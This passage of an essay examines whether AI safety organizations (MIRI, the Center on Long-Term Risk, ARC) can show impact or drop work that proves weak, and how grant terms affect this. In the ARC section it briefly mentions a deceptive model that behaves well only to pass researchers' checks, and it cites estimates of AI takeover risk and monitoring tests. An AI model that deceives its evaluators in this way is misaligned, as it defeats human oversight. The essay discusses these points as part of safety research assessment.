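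Officials also respond to events. In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR and Redwood had investigated the breach, but OpenAI had also published its own account, so the state could have learned of it without the nonprofits. The nonprofits' report may have made the case easier to argue. Court filings that relied on findings available only in that report would be good evidence that it did.

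Testimony is another output that people easily mistake for an effect. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate, which shows that senators were willing to listen to him. A changed vote or a clause in a bill would show his influence if a senator traced it to what he said.

Suppose a group could prove it had written the main clause of an audit law. Other groups might have proposed something similar, and a serious incident might have persuaded legislators to act without any proposal. If the law would otherwise have passed a year later, the group's effect was one extra year of audits. That could still be valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI, but it is much less than the law's whole effect. The value of that year depends on whether the audits find real dangers and whether companies deal with them.

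### The last verified links

| Kind of work | Last verified link | Evidence | First link not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | A developer repaired weaknesses that outsiders had found | METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | Whether the repairs lowered the risk of a catastrophe |
| Technical research | A developer agreed to use a method on its unreleased models | OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which is a company | Whether the method led to a safer model |
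| Training | Graduates took jobs in the field | Job records, which a programme can check | How many would have taken such jobs without the programme |
| Policy work | A state adopted an audit law | Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a particular group's work brought the law about |

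## Whether organizations change course when their work proves weak

Since nobody can trace the effects of AI safety work as far as existential risk, a useful test is what a group does when its own staff come to doubt the work. A group attached to its goal is likely to drop a method it no longer believes in, while a group attached to its activities is likely to continue because they still bring in grants, jobs and respect. Until their staff lose confidence in the work, both kinds of group behave alike.

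In the narrower sense, a group is decoupled if it keeps doing work it no longer believes in to satisfy funders or colleagues. A group that stops such work is not decoupled in this sense.

Neither persisting nor changing course is conclusive evidence of a group's commitment to its goal. A group that persists may be right and its critics wrong. Bromley and Powell expected organizations with an unclear link between means and ends to keep reforming, so a new strategy may only be the latest in a series. A change is better evidence of commitment if the group says what failed and gives up something to make the change, such as staff or donors.

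### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began looking for alternatives to the usual machine learning methods as a foundation for AI systems that reliably do what their builders intend. It kept most of this research secret. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed".

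Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. But they thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments.

A loss of funding does not explain the admission. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It put off a formal fundraiser until its plans were more solid. Because the research was mostly secret, donors could hardly have discovered the failure themselves, which makes the admission more impressive. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether MIRI was right to give up.

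MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it turned to policy and communication. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and should produce technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards.

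Some researchers lost their jobs because of the change. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the basic theory of how intelligent systems reason and make decisions. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. In August, team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

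MIRI changed its strategy before it knew who would fund the new one. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had $16 million in reserve but did not know how many donors to its technical research would support the new strategy, and that it would have to scale back drastically if few did. It also thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical, so money may have been one reason for the change.

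In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, including $1.6 million in matching funds. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 155 returning donors provided 62% of the money and 195 new donors provided the rest. Afterward, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

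By its own account, MIRI has changed its main strategy five times. It set out in 2000 to speed up AI and turned to the dangers of AI around 2003 (Campos and Schiff give 2005). It began building communities of people interested in existential risk around 2006, then moved to theoretical research in 2013, to the secret project in 2017 and to policy in 2023. MIRI gave up its first strategy because Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong to assume that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and it dropped the 2017 project after admitting failure. One would expect such changes from a group attached to its goal, although a less friendly observer could call the series perpetual reform. The changes do not show that any of the new strategies worked better.

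### The Center on Long-Term Risk

In January 2025 Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to reduce the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, known as s-risk. He wrote in the announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risk. He meant that nobody can say whether to expect such work to reduce total suffering or increase it. Karnofsky, by contrast, had thought the odds slightly favoured doing good.

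The three other members of the centre's conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton concluded that it made no sense for him to lead the organization. He had believed for six years that reducing s-risk was the most important thing in the world, and he described "no small sense of loss". He moved part-time to the grantmaker Polaris Ventures to lead its animal welfare grants and help with its AI grants. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worthwhile, but was not confident that it was exempt from his own argument.

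Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they took the argument seriously and agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict. They "remain convinced" that the centre should continue its mission, but their statement did not explain where Clifton's argument went wrong. It would still be unfair to call this attachment to activities, because Clifton had not found that the work failed, and successors who still believed in the method had no reason to drop it.

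The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported in its annual review that it had changed what it worked on, narrowing its research to two topics: how AI models come to adopt malicious personas, and how to get AI systems to use "safe Pareto improvements", ways of bargaining that leave no party worse off and could prevent catastrophic conflict. It also studied how its own proposals might backfire, which addresses Clifton's worry. Taylor left in August 2025, and after several departures the centre cut back its community building. It was seeking $400,000 for 2026.

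Some of the centre's more immediate effects are easy to check. It contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work. But such evidence could not have persuaded Clifton to stay in his job, because he doubted whether even successful research would ultimately reduce suffering.

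### A group that kept its agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an independent nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has kept its approach despite criticism from a former employee. It aims to explain step by step why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and use this to detect and correct misalignment. ARC also wrote the main report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice abandons in Wentworth's story.

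David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its research plan. He set out his objections, with ARC's support, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). ARC recommended his posts to readers of its website in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

One of Matolcsi's objections is that some facts have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", with little more to explain. But if researchers accept that fact without explanation, they might also accept that a model always behaves nicely when they ask it to. A model that behaved well only to deceive them would then pass. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could decide which facts to accept without explanation. A researcher at ARC came to agree that ARC could not avoid the problem, and thought it should work on the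 problem sooner than planned.

Christiano, who had left to work on AI safety for the US government, returned in 2026 as executive director. In a reply to Matolcsi, he wrote that ARC now tries to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to work out how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than someone who plays out a batch of games. Only facts about data from outside the system may go unexplained, and ARC wants those to be as simple as possible. Christiano called the new position bolder and easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by saying that a fact has no explanation.

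In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) also explains why he thinks the work is worth continuing. He sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of keeping AI under control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the best single backup. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

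The absence of a takeover could not confirm so small an effect. But Christiano also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance the Alignment Research Center (ARC) will find out within six to twelve months. ARC had earlier said it expected to continue with similar problems until it became "more pessimistic about tractability" or grew enough to branch out. Christiano's statement is a clear improvement, because an outsider could not have known when the staff had become pessimistic enough.

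ARC will still judge its own success, although outsiders have something to measure in a public contest, where entrants try to improve on ARC's methods for estimating the behaviour of simple neural networks with random settings. A sceptic could point out that ARC has revised its plan in answer to objections, and that a project can survive for a long time this way. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to assess the new answers. The sceptic will have a much better case if ARC has not produced the promised explanations by late 2027 and neither changes course nor says why.

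Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. This makes ARC less independent of AI companies, but does not affect whether its research works.

### What the announcements miss

These cases are known because the people involved published their reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups lose confidence in their work, ten stop and explain why, and 40 carry on without saying anything. Someone searching public statements would find only the ten and might conclude that AI safety groups usually stop when they lose confidence.

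Admitting failure may also be easier in this field than elsewhere. Several readers congratulated MIRI on its humility when it announced its new strategy, so such an admission can improve a group's reputation. A better study would list the projects that funders supported in 2021, check which were still running five years later, and ask former staff in confidence whether they had continued to believe in them. Like Matolcsi, former staff may feel able to express doubts that current employees keep to themselves.

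Funding also makes a change of course harder to interpret, because a group that loses a grant and announces new priorities can look just like one that has learned something. MIRI's case is clearer because it admitted failure in a well-funded year and adopted its new strategy about two years before the large donations. But MIRI could afford to stop, since it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and could live on its reserves while it looked for a new plan. A group with only two months of money might have to keep quiet and finish the work, even if its staff cared just as much about the goal.

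### Two grants for twelve reports

A funder can make stopping easier or harder through the terms of a grant. Suppose the foundation in the earlier example pays its nonprofit $50,000 for each of the twelve evaluation reports. In month five the staff try their tests on two models, one known to have a dangerous ability and one known to lack it. Both get the same score, so the tests are uninformative. The nonprofit has earned $250,000 for the five reports it has delivered, and it will lose the other $350,000 if it stops.

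The organization will probably carry on. The foundation will get its twelve reports, and seven of them will be a clear case of means-ends decoupling, because the staff are writing them to get paid and know they are useless. Anyone who regards the mission as the commitment that counts would also call this a policy-practice gap.

Suppose the foundation instead pays the same $600,000 in monthly instalments and lets the group stop or redirect its work. The staff can then spend three months developing a better test. But a group whose tests work well could also drift into a project it finds more interesting and call that a redirection. If it still advertised the monthly reports, it would have a policy-practice gap. The freedom that lets staff replace a weak test also makes this gap possible, so a single contract can involve Wijen's trade-off between remedies.

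Whether strict or flexible grants do more good depends on how often tests fail and how often groups drift. Suppose the foundation makes ten such grants, and in four cases the tests are uninformative. If it pays strictly per report, it gets 120 reports, of which 72 are useful. If it allows changes, the four groups with bad tests each write four useful reports in the last four months, which adds 16. But the foundation loses seven useful reports for every group with good tests that drifts away after month five. The flexible grants produce 74 useful reports if two of those six groups drift, which is more than the strict grants produce, but only 67 if three drift.

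The foundation could reduce drift by letting a group stop only if it publishes its evidence, such as the identical scores. A group with good tests could not honestly produce that evidence. This condition would suit evaluations better than theoretical research, where people may lose hope without a failed test to point to. Soares, for example, helped lead MIRI's project but could not say why it had failed.

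The terms also need to account for the staff. A researcher who expects to lose their job after reporting a failure has a reason not to report it. If the nonprofit's salaries come to $50,000 a month, three months' pay after an early stop would cost $150,000, less than half the cost of seven useless reports.

MIRI (2025) asks its donors for an even looser arrangement, in which it could try several unusual things that each have a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. It compares this to earning a salary instead of an hourly wage. The study of four multinationals partly supports such freedom, since the companies that adapted their programmes to what they learned had better results. MIRI has also shown that it will stop work it no longer believes in. Funders don't have that evidence about a new group, so they have more reason to attach conditions.

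### Questions for classifying an organization

Five questions cover most of what an observer needs to know about a real organization:

1. What did it promise, and to whom?
2. Did it do what it promised?
3. Which links between its work and its goal has anyone checked?
4. What result would make it stop?
5. Has it ever stopped work that it found to be weak?

A broken promise points to a policy-practice gap. If the organization kept its promise, the links between its work and its goal that have been checked show how much anyone knows about whether the work helps. Knowing what would make the organization stop, and whether it ever has, helps to distinguish an experiment that may fail from an activity that would continue regardless of the results.

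MIRI's recent work on policy and communication is a good test case. MIRI (2025) told potential donors that it would hire more people, try a range of ways to alert the public to the danger of superintelligence, and turn its policy research into detailed proposals that politicians could use. These promises are broad enough that many different activities would fulfil them.

MIRI has done substantial public communication and policy work. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025. MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. On this evidence, MIRI has no policy-practice gap, although a donor would need to check its new promises against what it did in 2026.

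Few of the steps that should follow these outputs have been checked. Interviews with the authors have had millions of views, and MIRI says several members of Congress told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is second-hand evidence that opinions changed, and MIRI says it remains to be seen how far this will lead to action. No government has halted the development of superintelligence because of MIRI's work, so even the intermediate effect MIRI most wants has not occurred.

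It is hardest to say what would make MIRI stop, because neither its 2024 strategy update nor its 2025 appeal names a result that would. MIRI considers its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, so another year without an international agreement would not surprise it. By its own reasoning, it would give up this strategy only if it found a better one, and it could continue for years without any sign of success.

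MIRI dropped its 2017 research as its main effort after about three years, when its leaders lost hope in it, so that research is better described as a failed experiment than as decoupling. MIRI's current work has a means-ends gap on the evidential reading, because nobody has shown that it has brought a halt any closer, but whether it has one on the causal reading is still open.

MIRI could give a better answer about what would make it stop. It planned to hire someone to measure which of its arguments and methods of communication work. It could publish what it expects that person to find and which activities it would drop if the results were poor. Donors could then check whether it dropped them.
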